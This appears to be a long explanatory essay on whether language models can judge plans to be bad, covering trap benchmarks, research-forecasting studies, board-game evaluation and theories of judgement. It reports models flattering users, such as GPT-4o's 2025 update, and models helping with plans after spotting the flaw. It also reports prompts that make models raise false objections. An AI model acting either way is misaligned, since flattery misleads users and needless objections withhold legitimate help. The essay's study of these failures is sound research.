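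Prompting the models to list conditions raised the share of HOB questions they answered correctly in all ten runs. GPT-5.4's share reached 74.8%, up from 65.8% without the prompt, while Llama 4 Scout improved by 6.6 percentage points to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout's gain came from questions without the requirement. On questions where the requirement applied, which the prompt was meant to help with, its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

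A fourth prompt instructed models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing, and to check whether their answer would still achieve the goal. This apparent request for mental simulation reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely by adding false alarms. The prompt introduced a problem that the user didn't have, so the result is weak evidence against simulation in general. But it shows that imagining an outcome helps only if the imagined situation matches the real one.

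### Knowing the requirement and not using it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may lack a piece of common knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions built to find out which. Each question requests help with a plan that cannot work, and includes prices, distances and times that can distract from the flaw by prompting calculation.

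One user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in a funnel with an open outlet and asks how many trips it will take. Another plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam whose results are already out. A third wants to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem instead of doing the task.

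Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, eight models avoided fewer than 30%, and the weakest avoided 8.8%. Models did worse on items that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues selected items that made models fail, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They tried each candidate on a pool of four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the model that answered identified the trap too easily, another program rewrote the question to hide it better. SaliTrap also contains no plans that would work, so it measures how often models miss a flaw but not how often they reject a good plan. A model that rejected every plan with a plausible objection would get a perfect score.

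Models sometimes identified the problem early and then helped with the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all items, and it identified the problem and refused on another 27.1%. It therefore complied in about 62% of the cases where it identified the problem early (44.0 out of 71.1). The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 20%. Wu and colleagues report 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but that figure excludes the items where it identified the problem and refused.

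Whether such a reply is a miss depends on what the user needed. If the reply includes a warning that the funnel won't hold sand, followed by the number of trips, the user can learn from it that the plan is bad, although a hurried reader might look only at the number. Another language model assigned these labels, and some replies may have been more useful than "complied" suggests.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge by returning to the cases in which four of them had noticed the trap but still complied. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was possible, such as whether a funnel can hold loose sand. Depending on the model, 90.1% to 96.5% of the replies were correct. When they kept the original story and added only a mild hint that something might be impossible, the range was 60.1% to 98.8%, with Claude Opus 4.6 lowest.

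This shows that the models had the knowledge in those cases, which is not surprising because they had already mentioned the problem the first time. The researchers did not repeat this test on the traps that the models had missed completely, where the models might have lacked the knowledge.

Better evidence about those cases comes from a prompt that told models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were suitable. On the full set of items, GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's outright failures fell from 43.0% to 5.0% of items. The prompt did not say what the problem was, so the model must often have known enough to find it. The prompt might also have made the models object to plans that work, as similar prompts sometimes did in CORE-100. SaliTrap cannot test this because it contains no working plans.

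Jo found something similar when he challenged Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice to walk by asking how the car would get washed. The model corrected itself in 95% of trials that had begun with the bare question. The challenge strongly hints at the answer, but the hint works only if the model knows that a car wash needs a car. Models therefore usually seem to know requirements this simple but fail to use that knowledge.

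### Telling people what they want to hear

A model can also recognise a bad plan but praise it to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The car wash failure was different, because Kévin gave no sign that he wanted to walk. But most people who describe their own plans hope to hear that the plans are good.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it gave "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had announced a full withdrawal by the end of the month.

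OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. A person who proposes a bad plan may reward praise at once and discover only months later that the plan was bad. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, describes the same problem more generally. If raters prefer to have their views affirmed, training will produce models that conflate supporting a person with approving the person's plan. A model trained this way evaluates a plan by how welcome the verdict will be, and a better world model would not correct that.

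The most direct recent measurement of how often models go along with users' bad plans comes from mental health. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) includes statements in which users propose harmful actions. About half of the models refused fewer than 50% of these proposals. Simpsybot had the lowest refusal rate, at 35.4%, and GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, refused 36.0%. These figures measure only how often models fail to refuse harmful plans, not how often they reject sound ones. They also cover users in distress and plainly dangerous actions, so they don't measure how often a model would approve a poor business plan or an unwise purchase.

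Experiments with people show why flattery is hard to remove. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which a total of 1,604 participants considered disputes with other people. A sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted sycophantic models more. Training a model on users' immediate reactions is therefore likely to make the flattery worse.

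A sycophantic model's verdicts would be unreliable even if premise 3 were false, just as a flattering friend gives poor advice even with an excellent imagination.

### A simulation without the car

To LeCun, the car wash failure looks like a failure to imagine, because anyone who pictures the end of the trip should notice that the car is missing. The distance sweep gives this reading some support. A simulation that included the car would give the same answer at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, but the seven models' immediate answers changed with distance, so they probably did not come from such a simulation.

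But a model can also simulate the trip and still get it wrong. Suppose its description of the situation includes only the person and the distance. It correctly predicts that the person will leave home, walk for a minute and arrive at the car wash, but it judges walking a success because the description leaves out the car. This seems to have happened in Jo's three failures, where the model wrote down the task as getting the person to the car wash.

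Jo links this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Any action leaves countless facts unchanged, and a system has to identify which unstated facts matter without checking them all. A world model cannot solve this just by predicting accurately, because something has to select what it predicts.

A right answer doesn't show that a model simulated anything, either. The model could have learned the general rule that washing a car requires the car and applied it directly. CORE-100 rules out a blanket preference for caution as the explanation for high selectivity, but a model could distinguish the couch from the lamp because it learned that couches are hard to carry. Li and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models.

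Even a robot built to LeCun's design could make the same mistake as the chatbots if its owner set its goal as standing at the car wash.

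## Judging research ideas before they are tried

Research ideas are a useful test of judgement because experts disagree about them, there is often nothing to picture, and a measurement eventually shows who was right. Predicting whether a new way of training a language model will beat the old one is much harder than working out that washing a car requires the car, and researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out.

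The test fails if the result is already in the model's training data, as may be the case for later models with the newspaper and matchbook examples. Researchers can avoid this by using papers published after the model's training cutoff, unpublished results, or experiments they run themselves.

### Real results and altered ones

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* for 2023. Neuroscientists altered the result in each abstract, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods alone. The task is to pick the real abstract from the two versions.

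The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63.4% of the time, while 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Even the neuroscientists who claimed the most expertise on an item were right only 66.2% of the time.

The models gave these answers without writing anything. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a passage is to a model. If the model gives the *t* words of a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the perplexity is

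exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₜ)/*t*],

so a passage in which every word has a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. If a model predicts a text easily although an ordinary compression program cannot shrink it much, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The check could easily miss an abstract that appeared only once in a model's training data, because it gave similar results for papers that some models had certainly been trained on and papers they had not. More reassuringly, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier abstracts were more likely to have circulated before training ended.

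Training new models gives a firmer guarantee that the test abstracts were not in the training data. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small networks from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 and tested them on abstracts from 2023. They trained other networks on the same papers with all the characters in reverse order. The smallest networks roughly matched the experts and the largest surpassed them, and reversing the text made no significant difference to performance.

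A network that reads backwards meets the result before the methods. It can still score the whole abstract, because

P(methods) × P(result given methods) = P(result) × P(methods given result).

A forward network estimates how likely the result is given the methods, and a backward network estimates how likely the methods are given the result. The backward networks therefore seem unlikely to have succeeded by following each experiment from start to finish.

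However, BrainBench is easier than judging an experiment in advance, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result and may describe the background in a way that leads up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, including any hints of the result.

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked for numbers instead of choices. GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. For the older GPT-3.5, the correlation was only 0.07. A high correlation shows that a forecaster can tell larger effects from smaller ones, but the forecasts could still all be too high.

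### The better of two research ideas

Researchers with limited time must decide which ideas to try. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns this decision into a test. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The task is to pick the idea that does better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The ideas and results came from conference papers, but the descriptions left out the results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.

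The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a program that searched for relevant papers from before the same date. This system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. The researchers then gave 45 difficult pairs about language processing to 25 experts. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system.

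Of the 45 pairs, the experts got 22 right and the system got 29. Using only the best expert on each topic would have raised the experts' total to 27, but the researchers identified those experts by their scores on the same pairs. With so few pairs, the system's two-pair lead over them could easily be luck. The evidence that the system beats a typical panel is stronger, but it comes from one small field.

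Wen and colleagues also report that leading models without this extra training did no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1, for example, scored about 52%. But the score expected from guessing on this test depends on how a model guesses. Models often favour whichever idea comes first, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. A model that chose at random each time would score 25% (½ × ½), while one that chose the same idea in both orders for an irrelevant reason would score 50%. A score of 52% could therefore come from a model with no relevant knowledge, or from one with some knowledge and a bias towards the first idea. The experts judged each pair only once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing, and the test was stricter for the system than for them.

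Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, use the same rule and put random guessing at 25%. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public tables of benchmark results and trained models with 8 billion parameters, small enough for many laboratories to run. The best, a version of Qwen3, scored 20% before this training and 77.1% afterwards on 869 pairs not used in its training. GPT-5 scored 61.1% with no special training, in contrast to the earlier finding that untrained models only guess.

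A trained model might pick the better idea by recognising how people write about winning ideas. Mule and colleagues tested this by having another model reword the better idea in each pair, and the scores hardly changed. The trained models also chose the same idea more than 85% of the time when the order of the pair was swapped. But on the easiest pairs, most of them favoured the more recent idea, perhaps because newer ideas are often better.

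Wen and colleagues similarly found that adding the name of a famous laboratory to the worse idea did not mislead their system. They also had a language model suggest features that the system might be relying on, such as complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system chose correctly in 81.3% of pairs where a feature pointed to the better idea and 68.5% of pairs where it pointed to the worse one. The system therefore relied partly on such features, or on something correlated with them, but usually chose correctly even when they pointed to the worse idea.

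The trained models did worse on unfamiliar material. Mule and colleagues tested theirs on 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, using papers from 2024 or later. The version that scored 77.1% on language research scored 45.7% here, about the same as GPT-5. That is well above 25%, but too low for a researcher to rely on. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 new ideas whose results had never appeared on the internet, each paired with an existing method. It judged 21 of the pairs correctly (63.6%). If most of the new ideas failed, a judge that always preferred the existing method could have done as well.

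### How much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the score that a single idea would produce. They started with working programs for eight tasks from old public competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed 288 changes to these programs and carried them out. Half of the changes were meant to improve the program's score, and half were meant to sound reasonable but make it worse. Five leading models then read the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. These five models may have read about what worked in the competitions, but the researchers measured the effects of these particular changes themselves.

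Removing failed runs and unusable answers left 269 ideas. The researchers measured each change in score in standard deviations (σ), the typical spread of changes on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest R², 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes shared about half of their variation. Kimi K3 had the lowest, 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3 for 69%. About 43% of the ideas raised the score, so a judge that always predicted a fall would have been right at most 57% of the time.

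All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. Its accuracy varied greatly by task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. For the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the program's internal numbers small, and expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. The researchers ran each idea only once, so some of these errors may be due to chance.

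A model that favors its own ideas would be bad at filtering them, but Bansal and colleagues found almost no such bias. Each model's predictions for its own ideas were nearly the same as the other models' predictions for those ideas (a difference of 0.01σ). However, the ideas often didn't produce the intended result. Of the ideas meant to improve a score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

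### Games that few people have played

An experiment gives one measured outcome, which may be partly due to luck. But a computer can play a simple game many times, or work out what happens when both sides play perfectly. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used these methods to test judgements about 121 board games, mostly unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, the first player can win only with a diagonal row. The set also includes less novel games, such as four in a row on a 4-by-9 board, which psychologists had already used to study human planning.

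More than 450 people and a range of models judged the games without playing them. They estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the first player's expected payoff, which is 1 for a certain win, −1 for a certain loss and 0 for a fair game or a certain draw. For example, DeepSeek R1 estimated that a game requiring six in a row on a 5-by-10 board had an 80% chance of a draw, and that the first player had a 60% chance of winning otherwise. The expected payoff was therefore 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, which makes the game almost fair.

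For 78 of the games, the researchers could compare such estimates with the payoff under perfect play, either calculated mathematically or estimated by a program that searches many possible continuations. The table shows how well several judges' estimates matched this payoff.

| Judge | R² with perfect play | Within 0.5 of the correct payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated games with random moves | 0.39 | 57% |
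| Simulated games with extensive search | 0.89 | 91% |
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 0.31 | 60% |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 0.38 | 59% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |

The search program's score is partly circular because the program supplied some of the reference answers. But even simulated games with random moves gave a higher R² than GPT-4's immediate answers. Looking at the rules and recalling similar games was evidently not enough for GPT-4 to judge whether these games were fair. Later models trained to reason in writing did better than people.

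Collins and colleagues also asked how much fun each game would be, since a fair game can still be dull. Fun cannot be calculated from perfect play, so they compared the models' ratings with those of people, who disagreed among themselves. More advanced models did not consistently come closer to people's ratings. The models' written reasoning usually mentioned similar considerations, such as challenge and strategy, but their final scores differed widely.

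### The better of two bad ideas

Choosing between two ideas doesn't require knowing whether either is any good. Someone who has to choose between a paper bag and a sieve for carrying soup might sensibly pick the bag, but should really reject both. If a judge gives ideas A and B scores *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ, it picks A when *s*ᴀ > *s*ʙ. Adding the same amount *c* to both scores changes nothing, because

(*s*ᴀ + *c*) − (*s*ʙ + *c*) = *s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ.

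A judge that overrates every idea by the same amount can still pick the better idea in every pair. To call a single idea bad, it has to check whether the idea's score is below a threshold, and its inflated scores might never be that low.

The right threshold depends partly on how many ideas succeed. Suppose 1 research idea in 10 is good, and a judge is right about 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, it gives these verdicts:

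| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Bad ideas | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

This judge is right about 72 of the 74 ideas it calls bad (97%), but only 8 of the 26 it calls good (31%). It mistakes 18 bad ideas for good ones and only 2 good ideas for bad ones, because 90 of the 100 ideas are bad. Its overall accuracy is 80%, lower than the 90% it would get by rejecting every idea.

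A test with pairs would not reveal this. Suppose the same judge has to choose between one good idea and one bad one, and tosses a coin when it gives both the same verdict. It judges both correctly 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and gives them the same verdict 32% of the time, so it picks the good idea in 64% + 16% = 80% of pairs. That is close to the best scores on the tests by Wen and Mule, yet more than two thirds of the ideas it approves would fail. Also, two ideas drawn at random from the 100 would both be bad about 81% of the time, and then even the better one would not be worth trying.

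The judge can still save a lot of work. Testing only the 26 approved ideas finds 8 of the 10 good ones with about a quarter of the effort of testing all 100. Whether an idea is worth testing depends on how much a success is worth. In the study that supplied Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas, researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each one. If a failure is worth nothing, an approved idea with a 31% chance of success is worth testing only if success is worth more than 103/0.31, or about 330 hours of work. For a rejected idea, which has a 2 in 74 chance, the threshold is about 3,800 hours. Two laboratories that value success differently could therefore accept the same forecast and reasonably disagree about whether the idea is bad.

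To make this calculation, a judge has to know how likely it is to be right about each idea. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, the ideas it gives a 30% chance succeed 30% of the time. On BrainBench, the models were right more often when the two versions differed more in perplexity. This difference is a useful signal, but someone has to compare it with past results before it can be treated as a probability.

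In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined people's judgments on BrainBench with those of three language models. Their formula was fitted to earlier answers and gave more weight to confident judgments. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models alone were more accurate than people. People and models tended to make different mistakes, and their confidence helped to show whose answer to trust on each question. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

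Bansal and colleagues' predictions are closer to a verdict on a single idea, because each one is a forecast of whether the idea will make a program better or worse. But the size of a prediction can mislead, because an idea with a large predicted improvement will, on average, improve the program by less than predicted. The published figures imply that each additional 1σ of predicted improvement came with about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8σ of actual improvement, where 0.61 is the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted to the predictions. This is true even though Opus 5.5 underestimated the ideas that turned out to have large effects, since a user who has only the prediction can't tell which ideas those are. Both patterns are common when predictions contain a lot of error.

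### Learned patterns or imagined experiments

Several of these results fit direct evaluation. The BrainBench models wrote no reasoning. Wen and colleagues' system reached 77% accuracy when they trained GPT-4.1 only on which idea had won, but 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. The reasoning used for training came from GPT-4.1 itself, which was poor at the task, and they suspect that the model was learning from unsound arguments. This weakens the result as evidence against simulation.

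Mule and colleagues had more success with written reasoning. Models they rewarded for correct answers scored about 69% to 73% on the main test, somewhat below the 77.1% for verdicts given without reasoning. But the reasoning did not always matter. One model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training and still reached about 73%. Another gradually cut its reasoning down to superficial remarks, such as a claim that one idea was more recent, though the descriptions gave no dates. That model had the best scores of all on ideas from other fields and on Wen and colleagues' test, even though it was not using those remarks to imagine the experiments.

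Other results suggest that working something out in writing helps. When Bansal and colleagues let the models reason for longer, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved by about 0.1 each. The two weaker models did not improve. The models might have used the extra reasoning to trace what the changed program would do, but they might also have used it to recall similar changes or check the code for mistakes. Opus 5.5 had most of its predictive ability even with the least reasoning.

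Some models' reasoning about the games can be inspected, and another language model sorted it by method. When judging fairness, DeepSeek R1 played out moves in 15% of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 44%. The models that did this more often also gave more accurate estimates, but three models are too few to show that one caused the other. All three compared the game with familiar ones much more often, in 77% to 83% of their answers. For example, when judging a game of nine in a row on a 10-by-10 board, R1 reasoned from gomoku, a game of five in a row on a larger board, and estimated a 90% chance of a draw. Collins and colleagues conclude that some form of simulation or explicit reasoning seems essential for judging these games well.

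Different methods may work best for judging games and research ideas. The rules of a game determine what happens after each move, so a judge can trace the consequences. A research result often depends on many weak influences that nobody can trace one by one, so Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help on BrainBench. A model could also simulate outcomes without writing anything down, as Leela's chess network does, and we can't rule that out from the scores alone.

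Judging research ideas directly also requires a record to learn from. Wen and Mule could train their models because AI researchers publish thousands of comparisons on standard tests, which provide the regular cues and feedback that trustworthy intuition requires. Most other kinds of plan have no comparable record. Mule's model also dropped from 77% to 46% outside language research, which suggests that training in one field cannot fully replace training in another.

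## Whether a reliable verdict counts as judgement

Even if a language model's verdicts on plans were as reliable as those of competent people, some philosophers and scientists would deny that the model judged anything.

The model's verdict on the soup plan raises three easily confused questions: whether the verdict is right, whether giving it amounts to judging, and whether the model feels anything when it gives it. Counting misses and false alarms answers only the first. Someone who has lost the argument about error rates can therefore still say that the model does not judge. Whether that is a good reply depends on what judging requires besides being right. The main candidates are a commitment to the world, a feeling that something is bad, and sensitivity to reasons.

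### Commitment to the world

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that judgement requires commitment. He called what computers do "reckoning". They process representations that people can interpret, but they do not understand what the representations are about. For Smith, a system that judges must know the difference between how things appear and how they are, and must defer to the world when its representation is wrong.

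A blog review of the book, drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), quotes Smith's example of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. On Smith's account, it has no way to grasp that anything has changed. It cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there a moment ago. Similarly, a system could give the right verdict on the words "soup in a paper bag" without grasping that there is a real bag, which may not match the words.

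An engineer could answer that many sticks carry a serial number, so a program could check the number and refuse to copy. Smith's defender would say that the number is only another description, which a trickster could copy. But a trickster that good would also fool a person. The person differs from the computer mainly in how she responds once she learns of the trick. She takes back her claim that the file is on her stick, goes looking for it, and minds having been wrong. Apart from the minding, these are behaviours that researchers can test for in a system.

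Smith requires more than a reliable verdict. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a short summary of his position, he describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and holds that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close. In the book he also connects it with wisdom and even virtue. The reviewer at drossbucket finds this hard to pin down, because it is unclear when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is using the word as a placeholder for a future theory. The ethical requirement also excludes too much if the question is only about spotting bad plans. A swindler may see why a rival's scheme will collapse, and most people would call that good judgement about schemes.

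Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a related argument in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He asks readers to imagine discovering that their doctor has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The diagnoses would sound the same, but patients would stop trusting them. In his view, judgement relates a mind to the world, and people who ask language models to judge are quietly redefining it as a relation between a prompt and a probability distribution.

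Quattrociocchi's evidence includes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources and justify the ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions, but the people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He concludes that the models match human answers for different reasons.

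That may be right, but justifications are poor evidence for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used another method, and the fire commander who credited a sixth sense could not describe his own process either. In the doctor example, patients lose trust partly because they expect a doctor without experience of bodies to make mistakes, whereas here the verdicts are assumed to be right. As for the change of meaning, one could describe a person's judgement just as unflatteringly, as a relation between incoming nerve signals and a pattern of firing cells, and the person would still be judging even though the description is true.

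Quattrociocchi argues more convincingly that a model cannot check its output against the world. This is true of a model that only answers questions, but less true of the models that proposed changes to machine learning programs and then ran them, because the resulting score could show that their predictions were wrong. If he replied that a score is just more text to the model, he would need to explain why a doctor reading blood results from a page is in contact with the world and the model is not. The explanation may be the doctor's years of examining patients, but then the requirement is about how a judge learned, not what it does now.

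### The man who could foresee the consequences

A different view is that judging a plan to be bad means feeling that it is bad. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is the most influential scientific theory linking decisions to such feelings. A somatic marker is a signal derived from the body's emotional responses that tags an option as good or bad.

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposes that when a kind of situation has repeatedly come with a bodily state, such as the lurch of losing money, the brain stores a link between them. He places these links in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. When a similar situation arises, the person recalls the relevant facts and possible outcomes, and the link re-creates the bodily state or the brain's representation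 of it. This marks some outcomes as dangerous, so the person can drop them and reason carefully about the rest. Without these markers, the options look much alike, and the person has to compare them by slow calculation.

The theory began with a patient known as E.V.R., or Elliot, an accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removing a brain tumour also took out this region on both sides. Afterwards he lost his job because he was late and disorganised, and lost his savings in an ill-advised business partnership. His marriage also ended. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, discussing menus and seating plans and driving round to see how busy each place was. His intelligence and memory tested as normal or better, but he showed little emotion.

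In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him five tasks about social situations, which Linquist and Bartol describe in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*. In one, he had to suggest ways of handling a problem, such as persuading a friend to watch a different television programme, and he thought of more options than healthy people did. In another, he considered temptations such as keeping the extra money when a bank teller pays out too much, and he listed more consequences than healthy people did. He was also better than them at planning the steps towards a goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. His reasoning about moral dilemmas was about as sophisticated as a typical adult's.

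E.V.R. could foresee what would follow from an action but still chose badly in life. This suggests that simulating outcomes is not enough to choose well, which fits the earlier point that something must still evaluate a predicted outcome. In Damasio's explanation, E.V.R. could describe the outcomes but lacked the markers that would have steered him away from the bad ones.

Linquist and Bartol draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that if E.V.R. could generate options, trace their consequences and resolve moral dilemmas, his ability to weigh a decision was probably intact. His trouble may have been in noticing that a situation called for a decision, or in acting on what he had decided. An early report described him as lacking any automatic drive to start the day's routines. Accounts of his hesitation conflict. Saver and Damasio reported that he was reluctant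 to choose in the moral dilemmas and needed prompting, but an earlier paper had said he always answered such questions without hesitation, and neither gave figures.

If Linquist and Bartol are right, the case is evidence that judging an idea to be bad does not require feeling that it is bad. E.V.R. judged described situations well despite his flattened emotions, and a language model also receives plans as descriptions. However, feeling may have contributed to his good answers. When patients with this kind of damage looked silently at disturbing pictures, their skin conductance did not rise as other people's did, but it rose normally when they described the pictures aloud. Putting a situation into words may have restored some of the missing response. The five tasks also involved only one patient, and Linquist and Bartol knew of no attempt to repeat them.

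### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group wanted a laboratory task that would expose the problem, and Antoine Bechara devised the Iowa gambling task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each time from four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, but ten cards bring penalties totalling $1,250. Cards in C and D pay only $50, with penalties of $250 per ten cards. The average results per card are

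A and B: 100 − 125 = −$25

C and D: 50 − 25 = +$25.

The players do not know this, and A and B look better until the penalties arrive. In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B and had to borrow more money. In a later study, healthy players began to show a rise in skin conductance just before they picked from a bad deck. The patients showed no such rise, although they reacted normally after losing money. Damasio interprets the rise as a warning against the bad decks.

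A card-game study by Bechara and his colleagues is especially relevant to whether knowing that a choice is bad is enough. They stopped the game every ten cards to ask what players understood. Half the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. About 30% of the healthy players never clearly understood the game, yet they played normally.

Critics have since weakened the case for a link between these choices and bodily feelings, and *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviews their findings. Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average result, as *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, so the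 alarm could result from that knowledge instead of substituting for it.

The skin response may also reflect the size of the stakes. In another experiment, researchers changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but their skin conductance now rose more before they chose from those decks. Damasio's group replied that markers can signal good prospects as well as bad ones, or that conscious assessment overrode a warning about large penalties. If both explanations are allowed, it is hard to say which skin response would count against the theory.

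If signals from the body guide the choices, people who lack those signals should play badly. But six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nervous system from producing many automatic bodily responses, played better than healthy people, and people with spinal cord injuries in the neck played normally. Defenders reply that signals could still reach the brain by other routes, and that the brain can represent a bodily state without the body taking part. Dunn and colleagues object that almost no experiment could block every route, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that other defenders consider none of the criticisms fatal and say that critics wrongly assume markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

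Even if the theory is right, it does not make feeling a requirement. Damasio says that markers can work without a person's awareness, and that people make many everyday decisions without feelings. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also objects that, in Damasio's sequence, the bodily response comes after the brain has evaluated the rewards and punishments involved. Some evaluation therefore happens before there is anything to feel.

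### A signal that discards ideas

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes how a brain could reject an idea without any distress, using a signal he calls "valence" that it assigns to thoughts. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it stays in mind and may lead to action. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. The brain learns to assign valence from past rewards, much as a reinforcement learning program learns to score its options.

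Valence differs from pleasure. Someone who is cold may not enjoy climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence because it includes being warm. A person solving an equation may think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and try something else. The idea has negative valence, but the person feels nothing unpleasant. This is a good description of how people reject most bad ideas, including the soup plan.

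In Byrnes's account, valence is a signal that controls whether a thought stays or goes. A copy of the signal also reaches the part of the brain that learns to predict sights, sounds and other sensations, which lets people notice a valence or imagine one they do not currently have. Byrnes counts valence among the dimensions of conscious experience in people, but he defines its controlling role by what the signal does. A program could therefore contain a signal that plays this role, and his account would leave open whether the program felt anything.

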